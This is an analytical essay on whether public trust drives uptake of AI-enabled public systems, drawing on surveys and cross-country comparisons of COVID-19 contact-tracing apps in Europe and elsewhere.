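# Does public trust drive uptake of AI-enabled public systems? The evidence from contact-tracing apps

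## The claim that trust drives uptake, and how it can be tested

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read chest X-rays, sort planning documents, look for fraud and answer questions from the public. An AI-enabled public system is a service or tool, run by a public body or by a company on its behalf, in which software makes predictions, gives answers or takes part in decisions. Some of these systems work whether or not the public notices them, but others are useful only if people decide to use them. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic say that people use a system when they trust it, so a government that wants more use must first build trust.

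The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unplanned test of this explanation. Within about a year, dozens of countries released contact-tracing apps, which record encounters or visits on a phone and warn users who were near someone who later tested positive. The apps were very similar, but only some of the governments releasing them had their citizens' trust, and a few governments made the app compulsory.

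### Official statements of the claim

The fullest version of the argument is in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for an EU law on AI. After listing shortages of investment and skills, the Commission, the EU's executive body, added without citing a source that "lack of trust is a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". It concluded that a clear European legal framework would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". This argument depends on two claims, that rules build trust and that trust increases use, and either could be false even if the other is true.

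President Donald Trump made the link from trust to use part of US federal policy in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). He wrote that "the ongoing adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust", and that agencies must therefore design, buy and use AI in ways that foster that trust. In April 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies to speed up their use of AI by focusing on innovation, governance and public trust, in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo supports the claim less directly because it governs agencies' own use of AI. The adopters are officials, and public trust gives them room to act more than it motivates citizens to use AI.

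British ministers have been blunter. In January 2026, in an update to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), they called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". In June the then Technology Secretary, Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, told a largely business audience that trust in AI, along with the knowledge that the tools are reliable, was "absolutely critical to adoption". Kendall joined the belief that a system is responsibly run with the belief that it works, though people can hold one without the other.

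Officials who say that trust drives uptake are making a causal claim. If trusting people merely happen to be more likely to use public technology, spending and laws that raise trust will not change uptake.

### Trust, and trust in whom

The usual academic definition of trust comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). As Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) summarise it in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. It rests on three beliefs about that party: that it can do the job (ability), that it cares what happens to the person trusting it (benevolence), and that it keeps its word and follows decent principles (integrity). Someone might think a health ministry kind and honest and still doubt that it can run an app.

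Trust in this sense is a belief plus a readiness to act on it, while trustworthiness is whether the party deserves the trust. The Commission conflated the two when it called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. People act on what they believe, so on the official account, uptake should depend on a system's reputation, whether or not the system deserves it.

The question of who the other party is matters just as much. A person who installs a contact-tracing app may have to rely on at least three:

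- the government, which could hand the records to the police or keep them after the pandemic;
- the health service, which has to confirm infections, protect medical information and give sensible advice;
- the software, which has to measure distance properly and resist hackers.

These judgements can differ. Lucau and colleagues note that confidence in a parliament depends mostly on its integrity and good will, whereas trust in AI also depends on the machine's ability and the intentions of its makers and regulators. Danes trust their parliament far more than Romanians trust theirs, but they trust AI no more than Romanians do. In *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020) advised governments to consider handing the app to a reputable health authority at arm's length from ministers. They added that trust in Apple or Google would matter more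 if the phone's operating system did the tracing. A survey question about "the government" can therefore fail to measure the kind of trust that matters for uptake.

Trust also differs from perceived efficacy, a person's belief that the system works and is worthwhile. The two overlap, since trusting an institution partly means believing it is competent. But someone may fully trust the health service and still think the app is pointless because few other people have installed it.

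### Uptake, and uptake of what

Uptake is the share of a population that has installed or registered for a system, so an uptake figure means little unless its denominator is known. *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (Chen and Thio, 2021), which compared national apps as of the winter of 2020–21, listed three possible denominators: everyone in the country, adults only, or adults with a smartphone. Governments used different denominators when they set targets. Australia aimed for 40% of its population, Singapore for at least 70%, and the United Kingdom for 80% of smartphone owners. If seven people in ten own a smartphone, the British target comes to 56% of the population.

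Most of the figures Chen and Thio could find were download counts. Active use, meaning the app runs as intended with Bluetooth on, is lower because people delete apps, switch off Bluetooth or change phones. People also do less than they tell surveys they will, which is known as the intention-behaviour gap.

With those cautions, uptake varied widely. Among countries with voluntary systems, Chen and Thio put it at roughly 55–65% in New Zealand, 45–55% in Ireland, and under 10% in South Africa. They put it at 85–95% in Qatar, which had a mandate, a legal duty to use the system, with up to three years in prison for refusal. Other states used an access condition, a rule that lets people into places or services only if they use the system. China called its health code voluntary, but people needed it to enter many buildings and public areas. India made its app effectively mandatory for most people,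 yet Chen and Thio estimate that uptake reached only 15–25%. A mandate cannot make people install an app if they don't own a phone.

### How a Bluetooth contact-tracing app works

The apps were meant to fix a problem of speed. People with COVID-19 become infectious a day or two before they have symptoms, and the people they infect become infectious on average three to four days after exposure. Human contact tracers, who interview patients and telephone their contacts, have very little time, and patients forget people or never knew their names. An app could do the same job in these steps:

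1. A user installs the app and leaves Bluetooth, the short-range radio in every smartphone, switched on. The phone sends out a code that changes often and contains no name.
2. When two phones with the app come close, each stores the other's code, with the time and the strength of the signal. A strong signal suggests a short distance.
3. The software applies a rule to decide which encounters were risky. Altmann and colleagues give the typical example of more than 15 minutes within 2 metres.
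4. A user who tests positive reports the result through the app.
5. The system matches the infected user's codes with the stored encounters, and the people at risk receive a warning and advice to isolate or take a test.

Designers disagreed about where the matching should happen. In a central system, such as the French one, a server controlled by the health authority holds the data and works out whom the infected person met. Some health officials wanted this because it gave them information for their other tracing work. In an on-phone (or decentralised) system, each phone keeps its own record of encounters and checks it against the codes of infected users, which the authority publishes. Privacy advocates preferred this design because a government cannot easily obtain anyone's list of contacts without that person's knowledge. Switzerland began with a central system and switched to an on-phone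 one. Most countries adopted the on-phone framework that Google and Apple built into their operating systems.

The choice between central and on-phone storage changed whom a user had to trust. A central server required trust in the authority's integrity, which Australia tried to strengthen with a law restricting use of the data. On-phone storage required less of that trust but shifted some of the reliance to Google and Apple. The two companies also barred governments that used their framework from making the app mandatory. Storage design therefore tended to be linked to whether an app was mandatory, so a comparison of countries can easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

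Some apps used satellite location as well as Bluetooth, and New Zealand began with QR code posters that visitors scanned at the door of a shop or office.

### Why apps with so little AI are a fair test

Most of these apps used simple risk scoring and little or no AI. The phone estimated its distance from other phones, added up the minutes of contact and compared the result with a threshold that officials chose. This procedure is very different from a language model, or from a system that learns from past cases to predict who is likely to commit fraud.

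Contact-tracing apps are still the best available test of whether trust drives uptake. The stakes were high because the software used rough predictions about people's health to advise them to stay at home for up to two weeks. Governments launched the apps for the same purpose at nearly the same time, under different rules and with different levels of public trust. In most countries, people chose whether to install the app, and those choices could be counted. Government uses of AI seldom involve such a choice. The UK Government reports that AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, some 2.4 million scans, but patients have no app to install or ignore, so those scans are not evidence of whether patients trust the software.

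Contact-tracing apps are an incomplete test of whether trust drives uptake of AI-enabled public systems. The Commission listed opaque decisions, discrimination and intrusion into private life among the risks of AI. The apps raised acute concerns about privacy but hardly any about opacity, so findings about trust and data will apply to other public systems better than findings about trust and machine judgement. Generalising is also harder because the apps were introduced in an emergency and much of their benefit went to people other than their users.

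### The network effect

Contact-tracing apps have a strong network effect, meaning that each user benefits more as more people join. The app can record an encounter only if both people are running it. If a share *u* of the population uses the app, and users and non-users mix at random, the chance that both people in an encounter are users is *u* × *u*, so doubling uptake quadruples coverage. Uptake of 10% covers 1% of encounters, 25% covers about 6%, 50% covers 25%, and 75% covers about 56%.

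Active use also counts twice, because both people in an encounter must be running the app. If half the population installs it but only four in five of them keep it running, 40% are active and coverage is 16% (40% of 40%). If only half of infected users then report their result, the system can act on about 8% of the encounters in which an infected person passed on the virus or could have.

People do not mix at random, however, and coverage is higher when app users are clustered. If a country had two equal halves that never met, with 80% uptake in one and 20% in the other, national uptake would be 50%. Coverage would be 34% (the average of 64% and 4%), compared with the 25% that the simple formula gives.

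For a person deciding whether to install the app, the relevant number is *u* itself, the share of their own encounters that the app can cover. Someone who expects only one neighbour in ten to join has little reason to install it, however much they trust the ministry. Other people's use can also matter through social norms, meaning what a person thinks friends, family and colleagues do or approve of. Both effects can raise or lower uptake while trust in the state stays the same.

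The belief that an app was useless unless 60% of people used it did some harm in 2020. This arithmetic helps correct it, because coverage rises gradually from zero with no threshold. Chen and Thio trace the error to work by Ferretti and colleagues, who calculated that 56% uptake would suppress the epidemic by bringing the reproduction number (how many people each case infects on average) below one, provided that people over 70 also shielded. Altmann and colleagues report that, in a British simulation by Hinch and colleagues, about 60% uptake would stop the epidemic and any lower level would still reduce infections. A model for New Zealand put the uptake needed for control at 75% or more, with human tracers working alongside, so even the figure for full control depended on the assumptions.

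A person who wrongly believed that the app needed 60% uptake to work, and read that 20% had joined, could reasonably decide that it was a waste of time. Low uptake would then reflect that mistake, but an observer who looked only at trust could easily blame distrust.

### Four ways to get the same correlation

If people who trust their government more are also more likely to use its app, at least four causal relationships could explain the correlation.

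Officials say that trust causes use. Installing the app means accepting a risk, such as the records reaching the police, and people who believe the government's promises accept that risk more readily. But use may also cause trust. A woman might install the app because her daughter nags her, have no problems with it, and tell an interviewer six months later that she trusts it. Researchers can rule this out for a particular app by measuring trust before the launch. Altmann and colleagues did so in five countries in March and April 2020, but they could only record people's intentions to install an app because none was available yet.

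A third possibility is that some other factor, a confounder, affects both trust and uptake. Chen and Thio sort the influences on uptake into motivation, access, skills and trust, and the first three may well vary with trust. Education could make people both more trusting and better at using a phone. Among countries, a competent civil service might earn trust over decades and also build an app that works. Comparisons of national averages also cannot show whether the individuals who use a technology are the ones who trust it, a limitation that Lucau and colleagues note for their own data.

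Whether to adjust for perceived efficacy depends on why people think the app works. If they think so because they trust the ministry that recommends it, perceived efficacy is part of how trust leads to use, and adjusting for it will understate the effect of trust. If the app's good performance produces both trust and use, perceived efficacy is a confounder, and the analyst has to adjust for it. Analysts can rarely distinguish the two cases with a single survey.

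Finally, trust may matter only when use is optional. If an app is mandatory or required for entry, distrustful people who need to go to work or buy food install it anyway, as Singapore's later experience with entry rules suggests. The officials' account could still hold for voluntary apps, but a government could raise uptake through such rules without gaining any trust. Distrust might still reduce active use, since a reluctant user can leave Bluetooth off.

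| Reading | If trust changes and nothing else does | If the government brings in an access condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust causes use | Uptake moves the same way | Distrustful people still hold back |
| Use causes trust | Uptake stays put | Uptake rises, and trust rises later |
| A confounder causes both | Uptake stays put | Uptake may rise, and trust does not follow |
| Trust matters only when use is optional | Uptake moves, but only where people have a choice | Uptake rises at every level of trust, and the correlation fades |

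More than one explanation can be true of the same country. The most informative cases are those where trust, a rule or the app itself changed within a few weeks, because education, wealth and phone ownership barely change in that time. Infection rates, lockdowns and news coverage often changed in the same weeks, so even a sharp jump in downloads needs to be checked against what else was happening.

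## Surveys in which people who trust more say they will use the app

The best evidence for the official claim comes from surveys. Researchers in ten high-income countries asked people how much they trusted the government or the health service, and whether they used a contact-tracing app or would use one. In almost every study, people who trusted more were more likely to say they did or would.

### Five countries before the launch

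Altmann and colleagues surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States between 20 March and 10 April 2020. They drew the sample from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region. Each respondent read a description of an imaginary app. In the British version, the National Health Service (NHS) provided the app and only the NHS had access to the data. People who failed a comprehension check could not continue.

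About three-quarters of respondents (74.8%) said they would probably or definitely install the app, and support was at least 68% in every country. Support was lowest in Germany and the United States. With other differences held constant, Italians were 15.1 percentage points more likely than Americans to say they would install it.

Trust made a bigger difference than nationality. People who completely trusted their national government were 25.9 percentage points more likely to say they would install the app than people who did not trust it at all (95% confidence interval: 21.6 to 30.3). This estimate adjusts for age, gender, country, health, phone habits, sick pay and the local death rate. The local death rate was only very weakly related to people's answers.

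The reasons people gave suggest why distrust might discourage them from using the app. About 42% worried that the government would use it for surveillance after the epidemic, and 35% feared that it would expose their phones to hackers. Respondents with little trust in the government were more likely to mention surveillance. Better software would not have resolved their doubts about the government's integrity.

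Altmann and colleagues also asked about automatic installation, in which phone companies would put the app on every phone and owners could delete it. Slightly fewer people (67.7%) said they would keep the app in this case, and the link with trust was even stronger. People with little trust also preferred to choose whether to install the app. Automatic installation normally raises uptake because it includes people who would never get round to installing the app themselves. If distrustful people resent it, a distrusted government loses some willing users and also finds it harder to use one of its most effective tools. Altmann and colleagues concluded that only fairly well-trusted governments may be able to use automatic installation.

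### What the reviews add

Most later studies found the same pattern. *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps* (Sujarwoto and Maharani, 2023) reviewed 27 quantitative studies of contact-tracing apps. Eleven examined trust, and ten of those reported that it was associated with greater willingness to use an app or greater use.

According to the review, the exception is a survey of 1,254 American adults from April 2020. In *Americans’ willingness to adopt a covid-19 tracking app*, Hargittai, Redmiles and colleagues (2020) asked whether people would install an app from any of eight distributors. Confidence in the federal government did not predict willingness to install an app from at least one of the eight. Confidence in the medical system did, and people with confidence in the federal government were more likely to accept an app that it distributed. About 37% would have installed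 an app from a health protection agency, but only 20% would have installed one from the federal government. The study is therefore better evidence that people judge the particular body behind an app than that trust doesn't matter.

All eleven studies come from high-income countries. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* (Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found 18 studies from the Western Pacific. Nine of them linked trust in the authorities to greater use, and three, including two of the nine, linked distrust to refusal or delay. These ten studies are from Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore, which are also high-income countries. The region's only study of a poorer country, Fiji, dealt with phones, privacy and literacy. Trust may well matter less where many people lack a suitable phone, but neither review can settle that.

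The two reviews also overlap. Both include studies from Australia, Japan and Singapore in their trust results, so adding their totals would overstate the evidence. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues warn that most of the studies they reviewed did not report which factors had been tested and found to be unrelated to use. Leaving out these null results makes a tally of the positive ones look one-sided.

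A tally also doesn't show the size of the effect. In one of the Japanese studies, with 25,482 respondents, about 20% of people with high trust in the government were using the national app, compared with 15% of those with low trust, so about four in five people in the high-trust group were not using it.

### Intentions and installations

Many early studies asked about an app that nobody could install yet. *Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices*, a French study, cites nine surveys of intentions towards a hypothetical app and only three about an existing one. More studies measured adoption as governments launched their apps. Sujarwoto and Maharani class 16 of their 27 studies as measuring adoption, but at least one of these, by Hargittai and colleagues, asked only about willingness.

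Intentions poorly predicted how many people would use the apps. In the United States, Switzerland and Italy, 55–70% of people said in April and May 2020 that they would download an app, but the share who actually used one was mostly under 30%, according to the news site Swissinfo. Downloads in Australia were also lower than earlier surveys had predicted. Countries where more people intended to use an app did not always have higher adoption. Italians were the most willing to use an app of the five nationalities that Altmann and colleagues surveyed, but adoption was 7.2% in Italy and 14.4% in Germany, according to a 2020 count cited by Sujarwoto and Maharani. Their review presents these figures as comparable but gives no clear denominator for them.

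One explanation is that online panels attract people who like technology. Blom, Wenz and colleagues made this criticism of Altmann and colleagues in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (2021). Blom's team surveyed 3,276 Germans in June 2020, in the week the German app launched. Researchers had recruited the panel offline by random sampling and lent equipment to people without internet access. The team estimated that 35% of people aged 18 to 77 had a suitable phone, could install the app, and were willing to install it and follow its instructions.

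The panel cannot be the whole explanation, though. Altmann and colleagues repeated their German survey with a panel recruited offline and got almost the same results. Their respondents answered at the height of the first wave, just after reading about an app that might stop the epidemic. By June the app existed and the emergency was less pressing. American support also looked weaker by then. In a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people in late June, 42% said they would download and use an app, according to Brookings' *Contact tracing apps face serious adoption obstacles*.

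Intentions are more reliable when people will soon be able to install the app. Blom and colleagues resurveyed 2,877 of their respondents within a month and found a correlation of 0.6 between stated intentions and whether people then reported having the app (1 would be a perfect match). This supports using intentions to tell likely users from unlikely ones, even if they give too high an estimate of total uptake.

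### Why one questionnaire can inflate the link

Even in a survey about a real app, asking the same person about trust and use at the same time can link the two answers when trust has no effect on use. Some people tend to answer favourably about anything official, while others are critical of all of it. People also like their answers to be consistent. Altmann and colleagues asked about the government at the end, after respondents had given their reasons for and against the app. Someone who had just ticked "surveillance" might well rate the government lower than they would have the day before.

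The wish to look like a good citizen can do the same. Suppose trust has no effect, and 25% of both trusting and distrustful people use the app. If a third of the trusting non-users claim to use it because they think they ought to, reported use among trusting people is 50%. If only one in 15 of the distrustful non-users does so, reported use among distrustful people is 30%. The survey would then find a 20-point gap in use between the two groups, although they use the app at the same rate.

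Some errors work in the opposite direction. A single question about "the government" measures trust crudely, and random errors in measuring trust make its link with app use look weaker. The true link could therefore be stronger or weaker than the reported one. Researchers in Germany later removed false claims about use by collecting records of downloads or of use on the phone itself.

### Who said they used SwissCovid

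Switzerland launched its app, SwissCovid, in June 2020, and a few months later researchers could compare what people said with official counts. For *Drivers of Acceptance of COVID-19 Proximity Tracing Apps in Switzerland* (2021), von Wyl, Höglinger and colleagues surveyed 1,511 members of an online panel between 28 September and 8 October 2020. Of these, 46.5% said they used the app, including 7.7% who occasionally switched it off. A column on the economics site VoxEU compared this with actual use of 21% and inferred that many respondents had claimed to use the app when they did not.

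The comparison is a little unfair because the 21% is a share of all residents, including children. Von Wyl and colleagues counted about 1.6 million active users in early October, or 24.2% of people aged 18 to 79, which still leaves a gap of 22 points. People had downloaded the app 2.4 million times by then, or 36% of the same age group if every download was by a different adult. So people who installed the app and then stopped running it cannot account for roughly ten points of the gap. They may account for the other 12, though the official method also tends to undercount active users.

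Von Wyl and colleagues think the main cause is that people on online panels are unusually fond of technology, with some over-reporting. Canadian researchers gave a similar explanation in *Drivers of downloading and reasons for not downloading COVID-19 contact tracing*, after more of their panel reported downloading an app than national figures implied. A panel with too many app enthusiasts will overstate uptake, but the gap between trusting and distrustful people could still be about right. False claims of uptake would exaggerate that gap if trusting people made more of them.

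The Swiss researchers asked a random subsample of 712 people how much they trusted the government and health authorities.

| Trust in government and health authorities | People asked | Share who said they used the app |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 60 | 22% |
| Some | 163 | 37% |
| A lot | 489 | 54% |

After adjusting for income, language region, mask-wearing and other differences, von Wyl and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 3.13 between the highest and lowest trust groups, with a confidence interval from 1.58 to 6.22. The ratio of users to non-users was about three times as high in the most trusting group, but this does not mean that people in that group were three times as likely to use the app. The interval is wide because the lowest group had so few people.

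Assuming these answers are accurate and trust alone explains the differences, reported use in the subsample would have risen from 47% to 54% if everyone in the lower two groups had behaved like the most trusting group. Most Swiss respondents already trusted the authorities a lot, and nearly half of those people did not use the app. These high-trust non-users made up 60% of all non-users. The potential gain would be larger in a country with much less trust.

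Of the 808 non-users, 36.8% gave as their main reason that the app was not useful, 22.8% that they lacked a suitable phone and 22.4% that they were worried about privacy. Only ten people mainly distrusted the government or doubted that the virus was serious. The share who thought the app was not useful had risen from 27% in July to 36.8% within three months of the launch.

Trust in the government still varied with the reason people gave for not using the app. Among those who cited privacy, 44% trusted the government a lot, compared with 61% of those who called the app useless and 78% of those without the right phone. Campaigns to build trust would have been most useful for the privacy group, about a fifth of non-users, and least useful for people with old phones. The "not useful" group is harder to interpret. Some may have doubted the app because they doubted the people behind it, and others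 may have noticed that few of their friends had it.

### What the surveys can show about cause

These surveys are good evidence that trust and uptake are related. The link appears in different countries, with different questions and after adjustment for the obvious differences between people. Fear of surveillance is a plausible mechanism. But 23 of the 27 studies that Sujarwoto and Maharani reviewed used cross-sectional data, collected at a single point in time or in separate rounds, and they describe the findings as associations.

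One difficulty is when trust and use were measured. Altmann and colleagues have no record of what their respondents later did, and von Wyl and colleagues asked about trust three months after the launch, when using the app could already have affected it. The evidence lacks a study that measures trust before a launch and then records actual use by the same people. Blom and colleagues came close with their follow-up, but they tracked intentions rather than trust.

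A general readiness to follow health advice might also explain the link between trust and app use. Swiss respondents who rarely or never wore a mask were much less likely to use the app, and people in Singapore who had taken more precautions against the virus were more likely to download the national app. Trust in the authorities might make people readier to follow health advice, or a cautious temperament might lead people to trust the authorities, follow health advice and use the app. As with perceived efficacy, a single survey cannot show which is true, so it is unclear whether von Wyl and colleagues were right to adjust for mask-wearing.

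Experiments avoid some of the problems of ordinary surveys because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. In a British experiment that Sujarwoto and Maharani describe, people chose between apps with different operators and designs. They preferred an NHS app that stored data centrally to both a government app that did the same and a system that stored data on the phone. This is better evidence that who runs the app affects people's preferences, but people were still answering a questionnaire. Comparisons between countries avoid this problem because the download figures come from app stores and the trust figures from separate polls.

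## Twenty-one voluntary European apps set against trust in government

Many European governments released similar apps under similar rules. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* (Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 of them. Each came from a national health authority, had an English version and had been available for at least four weeks. All were voluntary, which excludes countries such as Singapore, where entry rules pushed people to join. All the countries applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation or equivalent rules, so differences in privacy law should matter little.

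Uptake here means downloads as a share of the whole population, including children. The two right-hand columns give the researchers' ratings of each app, from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). Engagement, which is part of overall quality, covers how interesting, interactive and adaptable the app is.

| Country | Uptake (%) | Overall quality | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 50.7 | 4.24 | 3.80 |
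| Ireland | 44.9 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Iceland | 40.0 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| England and Wales | 36.0 | 4.21 | 3.75 |
| Switzerland | 33.2 | 4.07 | 3.35 |
| Scotland | 31.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 |
| Germany | 29.2 | 4.10 | 3.45 |
| Portugal | 27.5 | 3.92 | 3.10 |
| Netherlands | 25.0 | 3.99 | 2.90 |
| Belgium | 19.2 | 4.14 | 3.50 |
| France | 17.3 | 4.10 | 3.80 |
| Estonia | 17.3 | 3.86 | 3.00 |
| Malta | 17.1 | 3.82 | 2.85 |
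| Italy | 16.6 | 4.14 | 3.30 |
| Austria | 14.8 | 3.85 | 3.25 |
| Slovenia | 14.3 | 3.96 | 3.35 |
| Spain | 14.0 | 3.65 | 2.70 |
| Latvia | 13.7 | 4.16 | 3.45 |
| Czech Republic | 13.6 | 3.86 | 3.35 |
| Poland | 4.3 | 3.93 | 4.10 |
| Croatia | 1.9 | 3.72 | 2.60 |

Mean uptake across the 21 apps was 22.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A few apps with high uptake raised the mean above the median, which was 17.3%. Finland's uptake was 26 times Croatia's, although both apps were voluntary and had much the same function.

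### A scatter plot with no pattern

The VoxEU column that compared reported with actual use of SwissCovid also plotted app uptake against trust in government, and concluded that trust had "almost no predictable power". Its author was Nathan Sussman, an economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, according to the institute's *Economic incentives and regulation increase COVID-19 app effectiveness*. Many people, however, blamed distrust for low uptake. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, argued in *One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps* that governments had skipped public debate and that "low trust means low uptake".

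Sussman took the trust figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. He gathered uptake figures separately for Australia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Switzerland, and used *MIT Technology Review*'s tracker for the rest. The column does not give the number of countries or a correlation coefficient, so readers cannot tell how weak the relationship was or how precisely he could estimate it.

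Sussman's own explanation was that the burdens of using an app fall on the user, while many of the benefits go to other people. A warning can mean two weeks at home without pay, and most people who receive one may never fall ill, so a selfish person would do better to wait for symptoms. He therefore recommended paid leave for people in quarantine, rewards for using the app, and requiring people to show an active app to enter places like restaurants. People might respond to these burdens however much they trust the government, but that does not show that trust has no effect.

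### Ranking eight countries by hand

The OECD's trust figures come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people whether they have confidence in their national government. According to Our World in Data's *Trust in government*, Gallup surveys around 1,000 people per country each year and calculates the share who answer "yes".

The 2020 figures for eight countries in the table come from news outlets and a think tank. *Poland records second lowest trust in government in OECD* (Wilczek, 2021) gives 84.6% for Switzerland and 27.3% for Poland. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with trust in government* gives 80.9% for Finland, 41.0% for France, 34.7% for the United Kingdom and 29.5% for Belgium. Germany's 65.4% is from The Brussels Times' *Only Chile and Poland have less public trust in government than Belgians*, and Ireland's 59% is from The Irish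 Times' *Governments need to do more to tackle misinformation*. The Irish Times called this trust in "democratic institutions", but it was reporting on the same OECD publication.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Using ranks prevents one very high or very low figure from dominating the result. The calculation has four steps:

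1. Rank the countries by trust, with 1 for the highest, and then by uptake.
2. Subtract each country's uptake rank from its trust rank to get the difference, *d*.
3. Square the differences and add them up.
4. Put the total into the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of countries.

| Country | Trust (%) | Trust rank | Uptake (%) | Uptake rank | *d* | *d*² |
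|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 84.6 | 1 | 33.2 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Finland | 80.9 | 2 | 50.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 65.4 | 3 | 29.2 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Ireland | 59 | 4 | 44.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| France | 41.0 | 5 | 17.3 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 34.7 | 6 | 36.0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Belgium | 29.5 | 7 | 19.2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Poland | 27.3 | 8 | 4.3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The British uptake figure covers only England and Wales, but adding Scotland would leave the United Kingdom in third place. The squared differences add up to 32, and *n* × (*n*² − 1) is 8 × 63 = 504, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ 504, or 0.62.

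That is a fairly strong positive correlation, which conflicts with Sussman's result. But if trust and uptake were unrelated, a sample of eight countries would still give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in nine. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be anywhere from slightly negative to very strongly positive.

The result also depends heavily on the countries at the extremes. Without Finland and Poland, which had the highest and lowest uptake, the squared rank differences for the remaining six countries add up to 26. The correlation falls to 1 − 156 ÷ 210, or 0.26, which is closer to Sussman's finding. Removing Switzerland and Poland instead, the most and least trusting countries, gives 0.60. Finland's position largely explains the difference between these two correlations.

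The choice of countries probably favours a positive correlation too. Reporters tend to name the countries at the top and bottom of a ranking, and extreme cases usually show a clearer pattern than middling ones. The example omits 13 of the 21 apps, including Scotland's, though the British trust figure also applies to Scotland. Most of the omitted apps had uptake between 13% and 28%.

Adding Croatia would instead raise the correlation. In July 2020 Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions, found that trust in national governments was lowest in Poland, at 2.4 on a ten-point scale, followed by Croatia, Bulgaria and Hungary at 2.9 each (*Trust in EU recovers following COVID-19 responses*). If Croatia is ranked just above Poland for trust, the correlation for nine countries rises to 0.72. Adding or removing two or three countries can therefore move the correlation from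 0.26 to 0.72.

Sussman may also have used trust figures from before 2020, since he wrote in December 2020 and the press reported that year's results only in June 2021. A country's rank can change a lot from year to year. Belgium ranked 19th of 41 countries for trust in 2018, 35th in 2019 and 39th in 2020.

### Countries that do not fit

Trust in government matches app uptake most closely at the extremes. Finland had the highest uptake and one of the most trusted governments in Europe, while Poland and Croatia had the lowest uptake and two of the least trusted. In spring 2021, trust was still very low in Poland (2.1) and Croatia (2.5), compared with 6.3 in Finland, according to Eurofound's *Trust in national governments plummets threatening social cohesion across EU*.

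Britain is the clearest exception. Only about a third of people had confidence in the national government, yet the app for England and Wales had higher uptake than the Swiss or German one. This may be partly because Gallup asked about the government, while the app carried the name of the NHS, and people often trust a health service more than they trust ministers. Across the OECD in 2019, 45% of people had confidence in central government and 66% in healthcare, as Wilczek reported. The OECD also found that trust in the British civil service was 26 points higher than trust in the government in a 2018 survey. If Britons judged the app by the NHS, its high uptake is consistent with the official account of trust, even though it appears to contradict that account when plotted against trust in government.

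Switzerland had the most trusted government in the OECD, but a third of its people downloaded its app, compared with half of Finns who downloaded theirs. The Dutch were also more trusting than most, and scored higher than Italians on all eight measures of trust for 2020 in Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in others, legal system and politics; European comparison*. Dutch uptake was higher than Italian, but at 25% it was only slightly above the European mean.

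The Dutch government's choices may explain some of this. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*, a study of infected people in Amsterdam, points out that the health ministry decided against extra features and stopped promoting the app soon after launch. The English and German apps offered more, such as local risk levels or a link for booking a test. Euronews (2021) reported that Italy's information campaign collapsed in autumn 2020 as infections soared, and that opposition parties said they would not download the app. Governments can change promotion, features and party support within months, and a survey question about confidence in government does not measure any of these.

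Iceland's uptake was 40%, the third highest, although its app received the lowest quality score and required users to give a telephone number. Iceland would therefore also be an outlier on a chart of quality against uptake.

### App quality as a rival explanation

Kahnbach and colleagues examined whether better apps attracted more people. Two specialists in digital mental health and two in human-computer interaction design separately rated each app, using 18 questions from a standard scale for health apps. Almost all the apps scored high for how well they worked and how accurate their information was, but scores for engagement were lower and varied much more.

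The correlation with uptake was 0.35 for both overall app quality and engagement, 0.31 for visual design, 0.14 for functionality and 0.08 for information. A correlation of 0.35 means that quality accounts for about 12% of the variation in uptake between countries (0.35 squared). With 21 apps, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the results for overall quality and engagement could be due to chance. The researchers found a significant relationship with uptake for only one factor they tested, which was how well an app suited its target group (a correlation of 0.49).

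Each extra point for engagement went with about 10 more percentage points of uptake, so the researchers estimated that an app with the maximum score of 5 would reach about 40%. That estimate goes beyond the data, because no app scored higher than the Irish one, at 4.40. It also assumes that engagement causes uptake, but governments that expected the public to join may instead have spent more on their apps.

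The engagement result is as fragile as the trust result. Recalculated from the table, the correlation falls from 0.35 to 0.18 without Ireland and rises to 0.55 without Poland, whose app was the second most engaging but had the second-lowest uptake. The four raters also agreed less about the Polish app than about any other. Poland fits the trust explanation much better than the quality explanation, and Iceland, with a low quality score and high uptake, does not fit the quality explanation either.

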